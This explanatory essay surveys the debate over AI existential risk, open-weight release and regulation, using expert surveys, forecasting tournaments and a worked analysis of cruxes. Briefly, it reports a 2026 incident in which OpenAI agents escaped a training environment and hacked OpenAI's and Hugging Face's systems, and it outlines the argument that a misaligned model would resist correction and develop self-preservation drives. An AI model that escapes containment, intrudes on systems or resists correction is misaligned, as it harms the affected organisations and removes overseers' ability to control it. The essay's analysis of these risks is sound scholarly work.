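# Why researchers and policymakers are divided over AI existential risk, open release and regulation

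## What is in dispute and who takes part

Researchers and policymakers disagree about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is and what to do about it. They argue over whether advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently deprive humanity of control over its own future, whether companies should let anyone download their most capable models, and what governments should require of those companies. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the US broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies, whereas journalists often present the debate as a fight between two camps.

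### The three disputes

Existential risk is the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control of its future. Many people in the field estimate the chance that AI will cause this, and call that estimate their p(doom). Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that everyone in the technology world seems to have a different one.

The basic argument for worry starts from the fact that developers train a model on data instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, so they cannot simply inspect it to learn what it will do. Suppose a model became much better than people at planning and programming, and its goals differed somewhat from the ones its makers intended. Correction would interfere with those goals, so the model would have a reason to resist it, and people might be unable to overrule it. This could happen without malice, as in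 the stock example of the "paperclip maximiser". This imaginary machine, whose only goal is to make paperclips, uses up everything people need to live because all of it is raw material.

Sceptics answer that none of this would happen suddenly or without opposition. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) compares the two positions using interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. The pessimist is the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more while the system modified itself, and that extinction offers no second chance. The optimist is Yann LeCun, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize. He expects capability to grow gradually, leaving time for countermeasures. He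 also expects that people will have their own AI assistants, which will screen out manipulation much as a spam filter does, and that breakthroughs will spread through the industry too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

The dispute over release concerns a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. A developer can keep them on its own servers and sell access, or publish them as an open-weight model. People often call such models open source, though the developer may hold back the data and the training code. The argument is sharpest over frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, because a developer cannot take weights back once others have copied them. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks the real danger is that a few companies will hold the technology, and that broad access protects against this. But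 he has signalled that Meta may not openly release its most powerful future models, as The New York Times reported in *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington* in September 2026.

Proposals for regulating AI range from almost no rules to prohibition. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, describes one group that wants voluntary industry standards and little oversight, and another that wants licences for frontier models, compulsory audits before release and an international regime. Others take a position between these and would mostly extend existing law, for instance by applying consumer protection and antitrust rules to AI and requiring bias audits of hiring software. Senator Bernie Sanders goes further than all of them and calls for an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in every domain. Americans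 also disagree about which level of government should decide. Opponents of state AI laws favour pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws.

### From the pause letter to the calls for a slowdown

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) recounts that researchers working on harms AI was already causing objected that the letter gave speculative risks too much attention. The same year Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, signed a statement on extinction risk and told the US Senate that he favoured regulating powerful models, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto that listed "existential risk" among the enemies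 of progress. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of large models submit safety plans, undergo independent audits and accept liability for harms. In 2025 Congress came close to barring states from regulating AI for a decade, and California adopted SB 53, a milder law focused on transparency and whistleblower protection. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a training environment and hacked both OpenAI's infrastructure and Hugging Face, a hub for AI models. Singal writes that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. On September 8 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for a global slowdown. Altman and Elon Musk agreed, but President Trump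 refused.

### The groups

The AI safety community consists of researchers and advocates concerned mainly with loss of control over advanced AI and other catastrophic outcomes. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI and a former Google researcher, is its best-known scientist. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI, co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence could lead to human extinction by the mid-2030s. Much of the community's funding comes from effective altruism, a movement that began by seeking ways to reduce global poverty and later turned to threats to future generations. McQue lists effective altruists as a separate faction because they mostly fund safety work, while others do the work and campaign.

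The AI ethics community works mainly on present harms such as bias, surveillance and unaccountable power. Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the failings of large language models. Some members regard talk of extinction as a distraction that suits AI companies. The community's own programme can be quite radical. According to *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, wants technology to be accountable to marginalised communities and considers it legitimate to refuse a harmful system even if it is feasible.

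Accelerationists hold that AI should develop as fast as possible with little restriction. They argue that any restraint on progress leads to deaths that technology would have prevented. Andreessen is the most prominent of them. According to *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, anonymous accounts on X came up with the movement's name, "effective accelerationism", in 2022 as a parody of effective altruism. The "tech right" shares the accelerationists' programme and also holds that the United States must stay ahead of China. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, speaks for that view.

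Trump's coalition also contains a populist right that distrusts technology companies. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson worry about jobs, child safety, corporate power and traditional religious values. In September 2026 Bannon joined Sanders, a socialist, at a conference in Washington to demand restrictions on AI. They agreed on little else. Sanders wanted a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI altogether.

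The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor represent people who see AI as a "normal technology", though the two expect it to matter about as much as the industrial revolution did. In their autumn 2026 newsletter essay *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they call the extinction warnings sincere but wrong, and bad for AI safety.

Some company leaders accept that the risks are serious and keep building AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who calls himself a cautious optimist, supported Amodei's appeal but said the details still needed work. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, prefers rules for specific uses to heavy restrictions. Altman's position has varied. By mid-2025 he was describing the coming advances as gradual and manageable, but a year later he agreed with Amodei.

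### Why one line misplaces people

The news agency AFP gave the simplest account of the debate in September 2026. Its report, carried by The Standard of Hong Kong, set "doomers" (a label critics often use as an insult) against accelerationists, with a cautious group between them. This division fits Hinton and Andreessen but describes most other participants poorly.

Ranking the participants on a single scale can group people whose views otherwise differ. On estimates of existential risk, Gebru, Narayanan and LeCun rank near Andreessen because all four reject the extinction warnings. Yet Andreessen has likened AI regulation to Prohibition, while Gebru's institute would refuse some systems outright. Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments drastically underinvest in protection against pandemics, cyberattacks and other disasters that AI could amplify. On support for regulation, Bannon ranks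 near Hinton, although much of what worries Bannon, such as lost jobs and weakened religious tradition, is unrelated to machines escaping control.

Some people don't fit on either line. Musk has said for years that AI has a 10 to 20 percent chance of turning out badly, and he has asked for regulation, but he also founded an AI company and spent heavily to elect a president who opposes restrictions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI development at Meta, co-wrote a paper that describes superintelligence as the most precarious technology since the nuclear bomb. The New York Times dealt with this by including a "shifted" category for executives, and by sorting executives on how fast to go and politicians on whether to regulate.

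The maps also disagree with each other. McQue's guide places Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, among the effective altruists, while Xataka's lists him as the founder of a separate "rationalist" tribe. Grouping all "doomers" at one end of a map also hides disagreements among them. In *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, The Dossier reported a statement from around the time of Anthropic's stock market debut, in which Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and other safety advocates accused Anthropic of exploiting its reputation for safety to gain money and power. The Dossier is openly hostile to both sides, but it describes a substantial split between people who want a careful company to lead the AI race and people who want the race to stop.

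Bristow and colleagues think the problem is dividing the field into camps at all. They list many questions that people in the field disagree on, including whether intelligence is quantifiable, whether the concentration of power in AI companies is undemocratic, and how far people can steer a technology's course. Answers may correlate with the ethics and safety camps, but many people hold combinations of views that fit neither stereotype.

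### Three meanings of polarisation

Whether the field is "polarised" depends on which of three things the word means.

Polarisation can mean distance between opinions. If about half of all researchers put p(doom) below 1 percent and most of the rest put it above 50 percent, they would be polarised in this sense. Such splits are less common than heated debate suggests, at least among the public. *What polarizes citizens?* (Teney, Pietrantuono and Wolfram, 2024) examined answers to 817 political questions from an online panel in Germany and found polarisation on only a fifth of them, and it was moderate at most.

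Sorting means that people's opinions on separate questions come bundled together. In a sorted field, you could predict a colleague's views on open weights and state AI laws from their view of extinction risk. Sorting and distance between camps can occur separately. *‘Them’ without ‘us’*, a study of Brazil, points out that two camps may hold positions fairly close together and still disagree on nearly everything. Bristow and colleagues fear sorting because it removes "surprising validators", people who publicly agree with the other side on something and so make that side easier to understand.

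Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people in the other camp, however near or far apart the two sides' opinions are. One example is a reviewer who marks down a sound paper because its author belongs to the other camp. The classic measurements are of American voters, not of AI researchers or policymakers. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) reports that the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, on a scale of 0 to 100, grew from about 23 points in 1978 to 41 in 2016. It also describes an experiment in which participants chose between two candidates for a scholarship. About 80 percent picked the one from their own party, and even when the candidate from the other party had clearly better grades, the chance of choosing that candidate never rose above 30 percent.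 Such dislike can grow while disagreement on the issues shrinks. Sorting seems to increase it, because people whose identities all line up meet fewer opponents with whom they share anything.

### Disagreement about facts and disagreement about values

People can disagree because they expect different things to happen or because they want different things. For example, they may make different predictions about whether AI agents will escape control in the next decade, or they may disagree about how much risk to living people is acceptable for the sake of faster medical progress. The second disagreement is about values, so no experiment will resolve it.

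The dispute over existential risk seems to be mostly about forecasting. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that because almost nobody wants an AI takeover, researchers who put other problems first must find a takeover implausible. Koçak and colleagues tested a similar claim. They used language models to break the podcast guests' arguments into premises, paired optimists with pessimists, and traced each disagreement to its source. On existential risk, about 40 percent of the sources were beliefs about cause and effect, 26 percent were forecasts, 19 percent concerned present facts, and 11 percent concerned values.

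They contrast this with a dispute about AI companions. Eugenia Kuyda argues that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not dispute the measured reductions but doubts that comfort from an artificial partner counts as the good in question, so more data on loneliness would not resolve their disagreement.

I would be cautious about the podcast result, partly because guests on one programme are an unusual sample. Speakers also left over 40 percent of their value premises unstated, so the software had to infer them.

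The result also covers arguments about risk and provides little evidence about release or regulation, where values may matter more. Bristow and colleagues find that the ethics and safety communities differ in both their predictions and their values. The two assign very different probabilities to uncontrollable AI. In its research agenda, the safety community also tends to weigh the interests of the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the ethics community gives priority to those who already bear most of the burdens. Two policymakers who both put the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent could still vote differently on a pause if one thinks the expected benefits justify the risk and the other thinks nobody has the right to take it.

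## What surveys show about how divided researchers are

In January 2024, news outlets reported that AI researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The number came from a survey by the research organisation AI Impacts, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The survey team contacted people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered them $50 to take part. In October 2023, 2,778 people responded, 15 percent of those the team reached. Each person saw only some of the questions. The 5 percent figure came from a question put to 1,321 people, which asked how probable it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent.

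### A long tail of high estimates

The gap between those two figures reflects many low estimates and a sizeable minority of much higher ones. The median is the middle answer, so half the respondents said 5 percent or less, and that half cannot average more than 5 percent. For the whole group to average 16.2 percent, the other half must average at least 27 percent. The reported range for the middle half of answers also implies that a quarter of respondents said 19 percent or more.

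These answers vary widely, but they don't seem to fall into two opposing camps. Grace and colleagues also asked nearly everyone to suppose that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. About 38 percent gave extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, at least a 10 percent chance, but only one in ten gave them at least a 25 percent chance. Individual views were also more mixed than the labels "optimist" and "doomer" suggest. About 68 percent thought good outcomes likelier than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

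The answers shifted with the wording:

| Outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, supposing machines outperform humans at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

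The median in the third row, for extinction through losing control of AI, was twice as high as the median for extinction from AI in general. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than all of them together. Different people answered each version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a mechanism probably made the outcome easier to picture.

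Answers about dates depended even more on how the question was asked. Some respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, which put the same milestone 34 years away. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment with members of the public, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the form of the question. Estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events.

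I would therefore not rely on the exact figure of 5 percent. The spread of answers is harder to attribute to wording, because the 1,321 people in the first row all read the same sentence.

Researchers were more evenly split on how fast AI should develop. When asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 35 percent chose a slower pace than the current one, 27 percent chose the current pace, and 38 percent chose a faster one. But 70 percent wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more.

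### Who answered and who declined

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take an AI survey after reading its questions, and gave his reasons in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He thought many of the questions were written from the "AI-doomer" point of view. For some, respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that beats humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts. Once they assumed this, he argued, almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. He wanted a careful analysis of each risk, and doubted that most respondents had done one.

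The objection about the assumption applies only to the last row of the table. The wording in the other three rows does not include it, and the medians there are the same or higher, so respondents were still worried without it. The complaint about guesswork is more serious. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents have no known skill at forecasting.

Other critics worried that the survey had missed some groups of researchers. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to take part. She told Scientific American that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences, and that busy senior people are less likely to answer such emails. If she is right, the sample probably includes too few AI ethics researchers who are sceptical of extinction risk. Some researchers also pointed out that AI Impacts takes money from funders associated with effective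 altruism. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question.

It is hard to tell how much the result would have changed if the other 85 percent had responded. The invitations described the topic only vaguely, so most people who ignored them were not reacting to the extinction questions, and Grace and colleagues found no sign of a large bias when they checked. But self-selection can matter a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5 percent from a Harvard audience asked an adapted version of the same question before the event began. These people had chosen to attend and were not a sample of AI researchers, and the question's wording and answer format were different. Still, a poll that recruits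 people through their interest in the subject could easily make researchers seem much more alarmed than they are.

In the AI Impacts sample, respondents from universities and companies had the same median, 5 percent. The median was 10 percent for respondents who took their first degree in Asia and 5 percent for those who took it in Europe and North America.

### Tool or agent

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined whether researchers who share one opinion also tend to share others, which a spread of probabilities doesn't show. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 experts, about 10 percent, rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Most of those emailed were authors from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Field also included PhD students, a few LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the fellowship programme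 that funded the work.

The statements fell into two clusters, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". In the first, people who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated". They wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive sooner. Field defines AGI as AI that is better at research than the best human scientists. The second cluster combines the beliefs that advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

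This is evidence of loose sorting. Field counted two statements as linked if their correlation reached 0.25, at which one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. The clusters also group statements, not people, and many people agreed with statements from each cluster. Between 77 and 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent agreed that such risks are overstated. Those shares add up to at least 120 percent, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both. Someone can think a danger deserves professional attention and also think that those who warn about it most loudly exaggerate it.

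Safety researchers answered differently from other respondents. Their average agreement that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI was 1.29 out of 5, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry. But they made up only 9 percent of respondents, about ten people at most.

Field also measured how well respondents knew the vocabulary of AI safety. One term was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 percent had at most heard of it. The better respondents knew the term, the less they tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Another term was "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Of the respondents who knew it, 15 percent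 thought we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research and not from disagreement with its premises. The data fit that, but they fit other explanations as well:

- Worry may come first. People who find AI frightening go and read about it, while someone who finds the premise implausible has little reason to learn the jargon. Grace and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with a median extinction estimate of 9 percent among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5 percent among those who had thought little, and they warned that concern could be the cause of the thinking.
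- Safety researchers know these terms because of their job, and they are worried, which is often why they took the job. Only about 25 people in the sample knew scalable oversight well, so a handful of safety researchers could account for a good part of the gap.
- Knowing a term is different from knowing the idea. About half of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, which is close to what "instrumental convergence" means, although most of them could not have known the term well.

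The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so a sceptic could reverse the argument and say that worry comes from ignorance of how the systems work. A better test would be to give people the missing knowledge and see whether their views changed. When Field had respondents read a short text on AI safety, their views barely changed.

### What worries you most?

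A University College London survey seems to contradict these findings. The team asked researchers in more than 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4 percent mentioned existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6 percent), followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). Karanam answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not" but gives no response rate.

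The 3.4 percent figure defines existential risk narrowly. Another 4.0 percent wrote about keeping AI aligned with human values or under control, and 1.0 percent about humans losing their agency or purpose. The three categories total at most 8.4 percent, so existential risk isn't a leading worry even under a broader definition.

This result mostly doesn't conflict with the AI Impacts survey, because the two questions measure different things. When respondents are asked for a probability of extinction, they all have to consider it, including those who never otherwise think about it. An open question about their greatest worry records only what comes to mind first. Someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance at some unknown date, and sees fake videos spreading today, can truthfully answer "misinformation". That person's estimate would count toward the AI Impacts median, but they wouldn't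 be among the 3 percent in the other survey.

Karanam is right that extinction does not preoccupy most AI researchers, and the AI Impacts survey contains evidence for this. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, 86 percent of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, more than for any other scenario. But the same pool of researchers gave extinction a median probability of 5 percent, so it would be wrong to infer that they consider it impossible or would oppose precautions against it.

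### Asking the same experts again

All of these surveys questioned people once. In a Delphi study, the same experts answer questions over several rounds, and between rounds they see the group's anonymous ratings and reasons so that they can reconsider. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran one from September to November 2025 with 272 specialists from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. About 20 percent of those invited directly or through colleagues took part, and others volunteered. Participants needed at least two years of work on AI risk or three substantial contributions to research on it. This makes them better informed than a typical conference author and probably more worried, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. Even this study included few policymakers, with only twelve participants working in government.

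Experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm for each of 24 risks, rating only those they knew about. If organisations and governments carried on as usual, they gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe by 2030. For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the average was 21.5 percent. These numbers look far more alarming than those from AI Impacts, but "catastrophe" here could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, both far short of extinction.

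It is unclear whether the rounds brought experts closer together, because Saeri and colleagues report their final opinions but not how much those opinions changed. By the end, experts often agreed on which groups were most exposed to a risk and which should deal with it. They broadly agreed on the likely level of harm but differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks without historical precedent, including misaligned AI.

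The comments participants exchanged about AI pursuing its own goals closely resemble the views of Field's two clusters. Some argued that AI has no goals of its own, so any harm would come from human values imprinted on the model. Others considered AI deception well demonstrated and expected existing controls to fall short. All of them had claimed expertise in that risk, which is a further reason to doubt that unfamiliarity explains most of the scepticism.

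The Forecasting Research Institute is tracking opinion over a longer period. Its panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts every month, alongside members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), repeated surveys of different samples can show a shift in the average, but surveying the same people shows who changed their mind. In the early results, reported in the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, experts expect major effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about how fast they will come.

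The panel also had a problem with the wording of one question, which described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would later say each had happened. The institute first presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23 percent, as the probability of that scenario. But a panellist who is sure that progress will not be rapid might still expect 23 percent of colleagues to say it was. The institute revised its report after readers objected.

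More recent questions are more concrete. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of the world's population. That threshold is much higher than the Delphi study's million deaths, and it excludes a loss of control that kills no one, which AI Impacts counted together with extinction. The surveys' estimates of "the risk of AI catastrophe" therefore refer to different events.

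### What researchers think their colleagues believe

Researchers can also be wrong about how divided they are. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The survey took place in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of contested statements, then estimated what share of the field would agree. The analysis covered 327 active authors, about 5 percent of those eligible. Americans and Twitter users were probably overrepresented.

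Respondents misjudged their colleagues' views most on scaling. They predicted that 47 percent would agree that existing techniques, given enough computing power and data, could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17 percent did. Michael and colleagues suspect that public discussion of ever-larger models had made the view seem more popular than it was. Researchers who argued against it had far fewer opponents than they thought. Respondents who felt completely sure of their predictions made slightly larger errors than those who felt only slightly sure.

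Respondents predicted their field's views on AGI more accurately. About 58 percent thought AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and respondents' predictions of that share were also close to half. Thirty-six percent found it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. That figure was 46 percent among women and 53 percent among members of underrepresented minorities. Michael and colleagues suggest that the harm AI already does to these groups may have made them pessimistic about managing future dangers. If so, concern about present harms and concern about catastrophe can reinforce each other, although the communities focused on them often argue.

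A year later, AI Impacts asked 671 researchers how they saw other people's views. Only 10 percent thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform humans at every task. But 55 percent believed that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. In the same survey, 58 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, so some researchers must share a version of the concerns they attribute largely to misunderstanding in others.

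## Different forecasts and different accounts of how AI would cause harm

Koçak and colleagues find it striking that the division persists even though almost everyone in the dispute wants to avoid a catastrophe. Part of the explanation is that there are no past cases from which to calculate how often advanced AI causes human extinction. Forecasters have to estimate the probability by combining smaller judgements, and their answers depend heavily on which outcome they treat as the default.

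Two people can reach very different estimates of the risk from AI without either holding an extreme view about any single step. Suppose one thinks humanity will survive unless five things all happen: developers build AI far more capable than people, it acquires dangerous goals, safeguards fail, governments react too late, and the AI manages to kill everyone. If each step has a one in four chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1 percent. The other person expects catastrophe unless three things all happen: researchers learn to control such AI, every leading developer uses the method, and it keeps working as the systems improve. If each has a 90 percent chance, the chance of all three is 73 percent, which leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe.

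Forecasters reason in both ways. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes one who called the first style "default-success" and the second "default-failure". The study tried to find out why such forecasters disagree, and it grew out of a larger project that had failed to bring their views closer together.

### The 2022 tournament

The larger project was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast threats to humanity and rewarded them for accuracy and persuasive argument. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after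 four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views.

Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked yet, but some shorter-range ones can. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports known outcomes for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects from AI benchmarks to renewable energy. Its full report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

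Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress. According to *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an entry in the online You On AI Field Guide, the superforecasters gave a probability of only 9.7 percent to benchmark results that models later achieved. They also expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030. Models reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

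The experts were closer on the Olympiad, but the two groups were equally accurate overall, so the record so far gives little reason to trust one over the other about 2100. Fast progress weakens the common sceptical argument that powerful AI will take longer to arrive than the experts think. It has less bearing on the argument that even very capable AI would be unlikely to kill everyone.

### Eight weeks of argument

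Some readers of the tournament's results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly encountered the arguments for worrying about AI, and others that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. The institute therefore ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree jointly design and carry out a study of their disagreement. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a paper on it in 2025.

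The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended or approved them. The two groups argued in an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they had to summarise that person's views. The sceptics read background material on AI risk and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

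The main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This is narrower than the usual meaning of existential risk because it excludes a future in which billions of people survive under the permanent control of machines. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected to the focus on extinction for this reason, and thought extremely bad outcomes were perhaps five times as likely as extinction.

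The groups ended about as far apart as they had started. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, though apparently not because of persuasion. Three cited the attention that governments and the public had begun giving AI after the release of GPT-4, and another had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, but the group's mean fell from 0.54 percent to 0.46 percent.

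Participants in other adversarial collaborations have reported more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars said that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they had not, and most of the rest said it was complicated. But some of those scholars had results from studies they had run together, whereas the AI forecasters mostly exchanged arguments and learned little new about AI.

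The two sides do not seem to have disagreed because they misunderstood each other. At the end, each participant listed the three best arguments for each side, and the lists each group wrote for the other closely resembled the ones the other group wrote for itself. Both groups reported, for example, that sceptics doubt long theoretical arguments and think it would be very hard to kill everyone. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence, since someone can summarise an argument without fully understanding it, and some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them. Misunderstanding could also matter much more among people who have not spent weeks on the subject.

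### What a crux can and cannot do

The groups may have disagreed about 2100 because they expected different things to happen by 2030. To test this, participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view on the main dispute. Participants and staff came up with about 250 candidates, and the project collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 and longer forecasts on four. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would think catastrophe was if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated the probability of catastrophe each person should hold if it did not happen.

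The calculation rests on a rule that every consistent forecaster has to follow. A person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they are to end up with each. In the study's own example, a concerned participant puts catastrophe at 25 percent and gives some event a 20 percent chance. If the event happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2 percent, and if it does not, their estimate will rise to 29.7 percent. The average comes out right:

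0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

If the average were lower than 25 percent, this person would expect to become less worried, and so should be less worried already.

This rule limits how much any crux can be expected to narrow a disagreement between two people. The study also describes a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 percent and gives an event a 20 percent chance. The sceptic would move to 3.37 percent if the event happened and to 0.41 percent if it did not. Suppose this sceptic and the concerned participant have the same event in mind. They start 24 points apart, and the gap shrinks to 2.83 points if the event happens and grows to 29.29 points if it does not. The expected gap is 0.20 × 2.83 + 0.80 × 29.29, which is still 24 points.

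The numbers are not a coincidence. Let *q* be the probability that both people give the event. Let *a* and *b* be their current probabilities of catastrophe, with *a* the higher, and let the subscripts 1 and 0 mark what they would believe if the event did or did not happen. As long as the first person remains the more worried one either way, the expected gap is

*q*(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + (1 − *q*)(*a*₀ − *b*₀) = [*qa*₁ + (1 − *q*)*a*₀] − [*qb*₁ + (1 − *q*)*b*₀] = *a* − *b*

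The two brackets are the weighted averages from the rule above, so they equal *a* and *b*. If one answer would make the sceptic the more worried of the two, the expected gap would grow. Two people can therefore expect a crux to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely the event is.

An ideal crux would be an event that two forecasters disagree sharply about the likelihood of, while agreeing on how it would change their forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent, and Bob, who puts it at 40 percent. Both would say 90 percent if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1 percent if it did not. Alice gives such growth a 1 percent chance and Bob gives it 44 percent. This difference accounts for nearly all of their disagreement about extinction, so they would agree by 2030, when they would know whether the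 growth had happened.

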